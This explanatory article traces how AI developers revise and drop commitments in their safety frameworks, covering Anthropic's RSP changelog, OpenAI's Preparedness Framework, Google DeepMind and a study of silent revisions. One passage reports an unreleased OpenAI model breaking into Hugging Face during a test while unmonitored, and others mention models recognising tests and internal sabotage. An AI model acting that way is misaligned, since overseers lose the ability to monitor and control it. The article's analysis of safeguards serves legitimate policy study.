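# How AI safety frameworks retire measures that no longer work

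## What does it mean to retire a safety measure?

An AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the risks it finds. These risks include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that their developers can no longer control. Anthropic published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

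Developers often rewrite their safety frameworks. Anthropic went through nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026. A rewrite can add a measure or remove one, such as a test, a deadline, a security requirement or a promise to stop. Removing a useless measure improves the framework, but some removed measures did a job that nothing else does, and outsiders can't always tell which kind was removed.

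### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

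*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve frameworks and divided a framework into four components: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. In practice, a developer first decides which harms it is concerned about and how a model could cause them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. For each threat, the developer then defines a capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for stronger protection, and runs tests to estimate whether a model has reached it. If the model has, the developer applies mitigations. A mitigation, or safety measure, is anything a framework requires to lower risk, including filters, locks on server rooms, tests and duties to report.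 The governance component sets out who makes the decisions, who checks them and what the public is told.

All twelve frameworks include provisions for updating the document, so none should be read as a permanent commitment. When version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP came out in February 2026, the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in its text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

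### From a test result to a safeguard

Biological weapons are a good example because most of the frameworks cover them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

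To find out whether a model has reached that point, testers can run an uplift trial, which compares how well novices do with and without the model. Anthropic did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and also tested how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen. These tests seldom give a clear yes or no. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons.

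At Anthropic those safeguards go by the name of ASL-3 protections (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). They include:

- classifier guards, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones;
- access controls, which let trusted users past the guards;
- red-teaming and bug bounties, in which people attack the system on purpose to find jailbreaks, meaning tricks that get around the guards;
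- security controls against theft of the model itself.

The last step is reporting. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the mitigations in place, how well they work, how they have changed since the previous report, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with all of them in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August has a section on what changed in the RSP since the previous report.

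If the safeguards aren't good enough, the remaining option is to hold the model back. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

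The chemical and biological row of the RSP also lets Anthropic change the specifics of its protections, but Anthropic promises to keep measures that are "equally or more robust" and to publish the updates. It can therefore swap one classifier for another, but it can't switch a classifier off without replacing it.

### Where a measure can disappear

The retirement of a safety measure is most visible in the text of the framework. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic took sophisticated insiders off the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security has to stop. An edit like this removes a promise, but it doesn't necessarily change how the company guards its models.

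A developer can also change a safeguard on a live model without changing its framework. Some of these changes are small, routine replacements. For example, Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page a 2024 plan to retrain its classifiers regularly against newly discovered jailbreaks. Others are larger. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a misuse detection system in which business customers, not Anthropic, control data storage. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get "zero data retention" on two models, meaning Anthropic does not keep their data. Someone who only compared versions of the RSP could miss these changes.

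Retiring a measure can also mean replacing or losing the test that triggers it. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the tasks it used to test how well models act on their own, while the RSP still named the old ones. It believed the new tasks were stronger, but it later listed the change among the cases where it had fallen short of the letter of its policy. Tests can also stop working without anyone dropping them. Bengio and colleagues note that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once most of them score near the top, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The safeguard that depends on such a test may remain in the written policy with nothing to trigger it for the next model.

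Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* they became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. So a company that deletes a sentence from its framework may also remove a legal duty. A duty can also remain after a company removes it from the main document, because developers write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published one in May to show how its practices line up with Californian and EU law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Lawmakers can also retire measures by repealing their own rules.

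### Five reasons to drop a measure

Retiring a safety measure, in the strict sense, means deliberately removing it because it does not work, nobody needs it any longer, or another measure has taken over its job (replacement). Developers also drop measures for other reasons. The examples below all come from Anthropic, which publishes a changelog listing what it changed between versions and why. They don't show that Anthropic drops more measures than other companies do.

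1. The measure turned out not to work. The first RSP called for a sixfold buffer between the models under test and the danger threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing could not support confident predictions about a precise buffer.
2. The threat or the technology changed. In the same revision Anthropic dropped a rule that testers use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's full abilities, on the ground that new research can make specific methods outdated.
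3. Something better took over. Anthropic replaced a fixed set of tests with a duty to make a positive case that a model is still far enough from the threshold, since its most accurate tests kept changing.
4. The measure works but costs too much. Anthropic stretched the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to as much as six, because frequent rounds took time away from more thorough ones.
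5. Competitors do not apply it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals did; the company gave up the unconditional form in 2026.

In the strict sense, retiring a safety measure means removing it because it never worked, because the threat it guards against has gone, or because a better measure has replaced it. Removing it for any of these reasons should not make people less safe. A measure that is merely expensive, or that rivals ignore, still lowers risk, so dropping it gives up that protection in exchange for something else.

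The exchange may still be a good one. Money and staff are limited, and an expensive test that lowers risk a little may crowd out a cheap one that lowers it a lot. The argument from competition is more contentious. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. But Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure themselves against one another, each one that lowers its standard also lowers the baseline for the rest. Neither argument is a reason to think the abandoned measure had stopped working, so a developer that relies on competition should not call the measure obsolete.

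"Weakening" a commitment means changing it so that it requires less, whatever the reason. This is distinct from retiring a measure, though people easily mistake it for the opposite. A developer that deletes a useless requirement both retires a measure and weakens the commitment, with no loss of safety. If it swaps one filter for an equally strict one, it hasn't weakened the commitment. Some removals are just bookkeeping. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company took a goal for better internal red-teaming off its public list in October because it had met the goal.

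Real cases do not always fit a single reason. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval, it argued that the extra time would produce better tests, which would make the change as much a replacement as a saving. It also disclosed that it had just missed the three-month deadline by three days. The facts are consistent with both a sympathetic reading, that Anthropic adopted a better method, and a cynical one, that it relaxed a rule it had broken.

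### Two opposite errors

A developer deciding whether to retire a safety measure risks keeping one that does nothing or dropping one that helps. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same dilemma for governments, which risk "entrenching ineffective interventions" if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

A developer could avoid ever dropping a useful measure by adding measures to its framework and never removing any, but this policy has drawbacks. Each test takes time that specialists could spend building a better one. Filters use computing power, and monitoring that bans suspicious users can also shut out people doing legitimate safety research. Worst, a measure that no longer works can still appear to work, so that staff and the public count on protection they do not have (critics of airport security call this "security theater").

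The other error, dropping a useful measure, causes harm less regularly. On most days it causes none, and the developer saves some money. The harm comes when somebody carries out an attack that the measure would have stopped. With biological weapons, that harm could be irreversible, leaving little chance to learn from the mistake and restore the measure.

Deciding whether to retire a measure is hard even for insiders, because its own failure rate does not show whether it is useful. Developers layer safeguards so that one catches what another misses, which is called defence in depth. Suppose one filter stops 95 of every 100 attacks, and a second filter, tested alone, stops only half. If the two fail independently, 2.5 attacks in 100 get through both, and removing the second filter doubles that number to 5. But if the second filter only catches attacks that the first one also catches, removing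 it changes nothing. Testing the second filter alone gives the same 50% in both cases, so the developer has to test the layers together to find out which case applies.

Outsiders usually have no such test results and can only compare the old and new versions of a framework. Stelling and colleagues found, for example, that Google DeepMind's framework used to name four kinds of evidence that its monitoring of released models should draw on, including misuse incidents and continued testing of the safeguards. The 2025 revision has only the general phrase "post-market monitoring". The company may have learned that the list was too narrow and now look at more evidence, or it may have wanted the freedom to look at less, and the edit alone doesn't show which. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public wording while strengthening its internal practices.

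How readers interpret the removal of a measure depends on how far they trust the company. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique, argued that society could not deal with the most dangerous level of persuasion in the company's place.

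A published reason for removing a measure helps, though it is still the company's own account. A stated risk tolerance, the most risk a developer is willing to accept, would help more, because outsiders could then ask whether the removal had raised the remaining risk above that level. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Most of the companies refer to "severe" harm or "acceptable" risk without giving conditions that anyone could check.

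## What have AI developers dropped from their frameworks, and why?

Anthropic has the longest public record of removals, and it explains most of them in the changelog at the end of its policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks less often.

The table lists fifteen things Anthropic took out. They come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and, for version 3.0, from GovAI's comparison of the old and new texts. The last column gives the main reason Anthropic offered, though several entries could fit more than one reason.

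| Version | What Anthropic dropped | What it put in its place | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Automatic ASL-3 for models that can copy themselves and keep running alone | A checkpoint that leads to more testing | The threat looked smaller |
| 2.0 | A fixed list of tests | A positive case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Something better took over |
| 2.0 | Full testing every three months | An interval of up to six months | It cost too much |
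| 2.0 | 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities | Matching the effort of likely attackers | The technology changed |
| 2.0 | The sixfold buffer | Informal forecasts | It did not work |
| 2.0 | A detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards | A standard for the safeguards to meet | Something better took over |
| 2.0 | Protection of ASL-2 models against scaled and distillation attacks | Nothing | The threat looked smaller |
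| 2.1 (March 2025) | Defining the next level's tests in advance | A review of all thresholds at each upgrade | Something better took over |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security against sophisticated insiders | Nothing | The threat looked smaller |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | The promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Promises that depend on competitors, Risk Reports, a Roadmap | Competitors do not apply it |
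| 3.0 | Security against theft by states, as a commitment of its own | A recommendation to the whole industry | Competitors do not apply it |
| 3.0 | A written case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace junior researchers | A recommendation to the whole industry | Competitors do not apply it |
| 3.0 | Safety levels for future models | Arguments that a model is safe | Something better took over |
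| 3.0 | Radiological and nuclear risks | Nothing | None given |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Unredacted Risk Reports for all regular-clearance staff | Unredacted reports for at least 200 employees | It cost too much (in secrecy) |

Versions 3.1 to 3.3 mostly clarified wording, adjusted thresholds and gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

### The 2024 rewrite

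In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced specific rules with general aims. It had set several numerical requirements in 2023, and kept few of them after a year of trying to comply.

The removal of the sixfold buffer has the clearest evidence behind it. The buffer was meant to keep the next, larger model from passing the danger threshold before anyone had tested it. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its methods couldn't produce confident predictions, so staff relied on observation and rough guesses. The company thought this was safe enough while abilities grew smoothly with scale, but said it might need proper numerical predictions later. Anthropic had learned that it could not measure the buffer, not that the buffer was unnecessary, and it still described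 the buffer as something to aspire to.

The case for dropping the 1% rule is less clear. Testers have to work to draw out what a model can do, because a model that fails a question asked plainly may answer it when told to reason step by step. Anthropic replaced the fixed share of computing power for this work with a duty to match the effort that real attackers would make. That is arguably the right target, since attackers don't limit themselves to a fixed share. But in the same review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of having seriously underestimated its models to be low, and began to track such gaps. Even so, it dropped a number that an auditor could check in the same month that it disclosed gaps in the testing the number was meant to guarantee.

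Two of the other removals were made because views of the danger changed. One concerned a rule in Anthropic's first RSP, which treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for ASL-3. Anthropic later decided that the level of ability it had chosen as the threshold didn't call for such strong protection. It conceded that it had chosen that level partly to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were.

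Anthropic also stopped promising to protect its ASL-2 models, which need only the lower level of safeguards, against large-scale attacks and distillation, in which an outsider trains a copy on a model's outputs. No model at that level had reached a dangerous threshold, so a copy would not be dangerous either. This reasoning holds only as long as Anthropic notices in time when a model needs more than ASL-2 safeguards.

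### Two edits in the spring of 2025

In spring 2025, Anthropic dropped two commitments that affected what reaching ASL-3 would require. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that May.

The first was Anthropic's duty to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below it. This was meant to keep the company from reaching a new level with no rule for when to stop. Anthropic's defenders had cited this duty. Zvi Mowshowitz's April 2026 critique, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an old forum comment by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replying to someone who doubted that the RSP set clear conditions for a pause. Hubinger pointed out that Anthropic had committed to develop, by the time it reached ASL-3, the conditions that would halt scaling after that level.

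Version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework dropped the commitment to have a set of tests ready, about two months before it would have fallen due. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels, so grouping them that way added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The point about levels is fair, but the new promise doesn't require Anthropic to have the tests ready.

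The second edit, in version 2.2, removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard covers. Until then, Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. It gave a reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 addresses. For biological weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (one trick that defeats the guards on every topic) than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. For AI systems that do research, the danger was sabotage by the model inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal anything.

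A stolen model posted online could also reach large numbers of people, so the argument depends on how few employees could steal one, and Anthropic gave no figure.

Nine months later, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for. Some thought it should stop even skilled technical employees with authorised access to the model. Karnofsky considered that unrealistic in the time available. He also thought Anthropic probably met a lower standard, which didn't require stopping sophisticated insiders, even without its main new security measure, a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Version 2.2 adopted the lower standard. Karnofsky doesn't say that this was why Anthropic made the edit, and the company may well have been right about the threat.

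### What version 3.0 took out

The changelog for version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has only two sentences and a link, and the reasons for the changes are in separate posts. The biggest removal was the promise in the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. People usually call this the pause commitment, because a company that can't build the safeguards in time has to stop training or deploying those models.

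GovAI's comparison of the versions shows that the commitment always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on the way to causing a catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the ground that this would add little to the danger, but it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI, including its own models, had become and press the US government to act. In 2026 it made weaker safeguards the starting point, to be strengthened if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas earlier versions started from strong future safeguards that it could relax if rivals didn't match them.

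It wrote this into three promises about competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument about their own, Anthropic will match or exceed their level of protection, and delay if it has to.
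- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" sets a high bar, roughly a model that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first two promises also depend on Anthropic knowing what its rivals have built and how well they guard it, which Karnofsky concedes is very hard to know. He describes these commitments as a signal of intentions and expects them to do little good or harm.

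Anthropic had also said it would meet a stronger security standard, level 4 on a scale devised by the think tank RAND, which is meant to protect a model against theft by state-level attackers. It now recommends that standard to the industry as a whole instead. It also dropped the requirement to write an "affirmative case", explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks before version 3.0 came out, Anthropic announced that its newest model fell short of that threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

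Anthropic removed its future safety levels in February 2026. This was a smaller loss than it sounds, because the company had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details later. But it also dropped an implied promise to define each level by the time it mattered.

GovAI noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy, along with references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but never a formal category. Anthropic gave no explanation. GovAI guessed that the company no longer thought these risks likely to lead to a catastrophe.

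### The case for dropping the pause commitment

Anthropic's central argument, described in the previous section, is about collective action. If a careful developer stops alone, careless ones take the lead. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the commitment because of a forecast, not because it had paused and been overtaken.

Anthropic also gave some evidence of how its original plan had turned out. The company had hoped to use test results to persuade governments and other companies to act once a model crossed a threshold. In biology, the models came to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous, partly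 because stronger models had come out before the trial ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but it didn't have the clear evidence of risk it had hoped to show others.

Karnofsky builds much of his case on what he calls the "grey zone", in which a company can spend years unable to show either that its models are safe or that they're dangerous. If the company pauses then, he expects others to see it as raising a false alarm, and rivals to find it easier to raise money and hire. He also doubts that a pause would bring regulation closer, because a proposal that all companies hold back is most credible when it comes from the one in the lead.

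Karnofsky's second argument concerns incentives inside Anthropic. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to stop or slow down. Karnofsky, who advised on these decisions, felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. If he's right, the commitment was damaging the measurements it depended on, which would be a good reason to retire it. However, he also says he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The evidence that the pressure existed is his own testimony, and there is no documented case in which it changed a result.

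Another reason is rigidity. Karnofsky thinks safety goals work when they are ambitious but achievable. In his analogy for the two versions of the policy, a runner gets a better time by chasing a personal record than by chasing the world record. The goal of making models resist jailbreaks on biological weapons was achievable. It gave researchers a reason to develop classifier guards and, he says, led many departments to cooperate that otherwise wouldn't have. The goal of protecting models against states could not be met on the timescale Anthropic expected. RAND considers its own top level of security, level 5, currently impossible. Staff preparing for ASL-4 could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline never came.

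Anthropic could have avoided the deletion by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, but it says it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. An honest deletion is better and much easier for outsiders to notice.

### The case against

Few critics wanted Anthropic to stop building models simply because its old policy required it to. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called that policy unworkable and agreed with abandoning it. According to Mowshowitz, he objected that Anthropic had made a promise, benefited from it and then broken it. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to the mast, like Odysseus. The governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said this impression had let the company dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments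 were more open to regulation.

Anthropic employees partly accept the charge. Karnofsky writes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that. Drake Thomas, another employee, said the company and its staff had shown poor judgement in making the early versions sound far more ironclad than they were. But he disputed some particulars, including whether Hubinger's comment was a claim about how binding the policy was. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn.

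The critics and the company disagree more deeply about what made the old commitment work. Mowshowitz argues that companies keep difficult promises because people will be furious if they don't. Karnofsky considers that anger one of the problems, since it makes companies afraid to correct mistakes. He thinks the old policy worked because everyone at the company knew that leadership had publicly declared a goal and that falling short would be embarrassing. If he is right, public goals should work nearly as well without any threat of a pause.

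The record can't settle this, because Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards while both kinds of pressure were present. The new Roadmap, Anthropic's public list of safety goals, provides a little evidence. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching some research projects and writing an internal report, neither of which sounds very hard. Meeting the third was more impressive, because it required Anthropic to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would do this by January 2027, but it declared success in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic judged its own success, but it did meet a difficult goal early without the threat of a pause.

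Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public risk reports, but feared a "frog-boiling" effect. Everyone can see when a model crosses a threshold, whereas a series of reports, each describing slightly more risk than the last, may never contain a moment that alarms people. Karnofsky would answer that thresholds had already failed to produce such a moment in biology. That answer doesn't remove Painter's concern, because even an unclear threshold can force a decision. In May 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether it had reached the biological threshold, but it activated ASL-3 anyway.

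Karnofsky observes that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do than to require something new. Mowshowitz also counters that, if so, lawmakers will find it harder to impose each commitment that a company gives up.

### GovAI's verdict, and a pause without a commitment

The two GovAI researchers who assessed version 3.0 were negative about it at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. But they had never believed that Anthropic would pause. If it wouldn't, it could either invoke the exception when the time came or admit the problem in advance. They prefer the admission, because invoking the exception would tempt Anthropic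 to argue that it was adding little risk even if that was false. Mowshowitz, despite his anger, agrees that it was better to say so early.

GovAI also stresses that Anthropic lowered none of the safeguards already in place. Users and attackers faced barriers no weaker in March 2026 than in January. The ASL-3 protections stayed, and Anthropic now promises to maintain them whatever its competitors do. The commitments it weakened were about stronger safeguards for future models.

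The verdict depends heavily on the new transparency measures, and Anthropic has since narrowed one of them. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance could read the full Risk Reports, so many insiders could object if the public version was misleading. Five months later, version 3.4 guaranteed full access to only 200 or more employees, with a minimally redacted version for the rest. Anthropic cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Those are reasonable grounds, but the wider access was one of the measures it had offered in exchange for the old commitment.

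In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. Karnofsky had argued in February that pausing alone would be a bad idea under the conditions at the time but might become a good one, and Anthropic had stated in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. Whether this pause qualifies depends on how long it lasts.

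A voluntary pause weakens the claim that Anthropic would never stop for safety's sake once free of the commitment, but it doesn't show that the commitment was useless. Under a rule, outsiders could have argued about whether Anthropic should have paused sooner and what it had to fix before resuming, but the company decides both when the pause is voluntary.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI made its main removals all at once, in April 2025. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical. The new version kept only high and critical. OpenAI said the two lower grades played no part in its work, which would mean that dropping them removed nothing it needed.

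One of those grades had set a limit on releases, though. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk. Under the new rule, OpenAI can release a model that reaches the high threshold once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. For a model at the critical threshold, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Both versions take safeguards into account, so the practical difference may be small. But the limit now depends on a judgement about what is sufficient rather than a grade on a published scale. An internal safety group recommends that judgement, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it.

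The revision also ended OpenAI's tracking of persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs on a mass scale. OpenAI had set criteria for the risks it would track, including that the harm be severe, measurable, and either immediate or irreversible, and persuasion didn't meet them. It said it would instead address persuasion through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. This meant that the threshold for persuasion and the duty to hold a model back no longer applied. OpenAI did not argue that its persuasion tests had failed or that models were unpersuasive.

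OpenAI's compliance document, published in May 2026, covers harmful manipulation, which the company had removed from its voluntary framework a year earlier. Legal requirements thus partly brought the topic back.

The most contested change was a new clause that makes it easier to remove measures later. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune reported that the clause could apply even to a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, and that safety experts were split on the revision as a whole.

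On paper, these conditions are stricter than the exception Anthropic had at the time, which didn't require the company to stay ahead of the rival in question. Both have the same weakness, because the company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether it has met the conditions.

### OpenAI's 2026 rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traced the decision to OpenAI's conclusion that its coming model, Astra, might reach the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and to a test in which one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that the framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

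OpenAI already had monitoring at the time of the break-in, but was not running it on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs.

OpenAI kept using its old framework while it worked on a successor, and its practices changed before its written policy. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra critical for cyberattacks under the existing thresholds, the first model to get that rating. At the end of the month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI hoped to require something close to them before continuing any large training run, and said it was still working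 on a framework to codify the practice. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was describing separate layers of protection for research, internal use and public release.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. In version 3, from September 2025, it introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, much the same danger, five months earlier. Since two leading developers made opposite decisions in the same year, the evidence probably didn't require either decision.

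The clearest loss in that revision is the list of evidence for monitoring released models, which the previous section described.

Google DeepMind had less reason than Anthropic to drop a pause commitment, because it had already made its promises conditional. Since February 2025, the company has presented the mitigations in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and has warned that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic took much the same position a year later and attracted far more criticism, largely because it had originally promised more.

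### How many removals rest on evidence of failure?

Of Anthropic's fifteen removals, only that of the sixfold buffer rests on a clear finding that the measure didn't work as written. The company couldn't measure the buffer.

Partial evidence supports dropping two more measures. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods, though it had also just missed the deadline. The thresholds behind its pause commitment proved ambiguous in biology, where Anthropic ran the tests and supported a long trial but still couldn't say how high the risk was. This is good evidence against relying on thresholds as public alarms, but weaker evidence against the promise to pause, because Anthropic never had to keep it.

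For some of the remaining twelve, such as the insider rule, Anthropic reasoned about what attackers are likely to do. For others it preferred a more flexible method, or cited cost or its competitors, and for radiological and nuclear risks it gave no reason. Such arguments can be sound without an experiment, for example when a model is left unprotected because a thief could do no harm with it. But Anthropic's changelog did not include a test, for any of the fifteen cases, of how well its protections worked with and without the measure.

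OpenAI's 2025 removals aren't examples of retiring measures that no longer worked, since the company attributed them to scope and simplicity. Its 2026 rewrite did start from a documented failure, from which OpenAI concluded that it should monitor more of its models.

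## How much of what is dropped can outsiders see?

Most of the fifteen removals in the previous section come from Anthropic's own changelog, so the list could be missing any that Anthropic did not mention. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) measures how often AI developers make silent revisions, which are material changes to a commitment that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. Where developers published some account but no redline (a marked-up copy that shows every textual change), they clearly identified just over a third of their material changes and gave no hint of another 30%.

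### Counting the changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers that had published a framework, along with each developer's changelogs, redlines and announcements. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced each commitment through twelve of these pairs. Five of the other seven pairs were revisions for which Anthropic had published a redline.

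A commitment, in this study, is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". Zhu took each commitment in the earlier text, looked for its counterpart in the later one, and recorded one of six outcomes:

- retained;
- strengthened;
- weakened, which includes commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another;
- removed;
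- relocated, meaning that it survives only in a separate document or among non-binding recommendations;
- added, for commitments with no earlier counterpart.

The twelve pairs produced 710 entries. A change counts as material if it alters the scope of the commitment, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds the developer, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording at the same strength does not count. Dropping an item from a list that began with "including" is material, because the developer had guaranteed every item on the list, but dropping one from a list that began with "for example" is not.

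Zhu then classified each material change by what someone who read only the developer's account would know about it. A change is announced if that reader would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. It is silent if the account names neither the commitment nor its group.

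Let M be the number of material changes, P the number that the developer partially announced and S the number that are silent. There are two versions of the silent revision rate:

- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

Anthropic's revision of its RSP from version 3.0 to 3.1, in April 2026, had 61 commitments and five material changes, four weakenings and one addition. Anthropic published a redline that marks all five, so the strict and lenient rates are both 0/5. Anthropic also described the revision in prose, in the policy's changelog and on its website. For a reader who had only the prose, P and S would each be 1, so the strict rate would be (1 + 1)/5, or 40%, and the lenient rate 1/5, or 20%.

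Anthropic only partially announced a change to how its Risk Reports are reviewed. In version 3.0, it promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each report, but in version 3.1 it promised only to ask for internal feedback. The changelog has an entry on how the company uses internal feedback, but the entry doesn't reveal that the reviewers no longer have to be separate.

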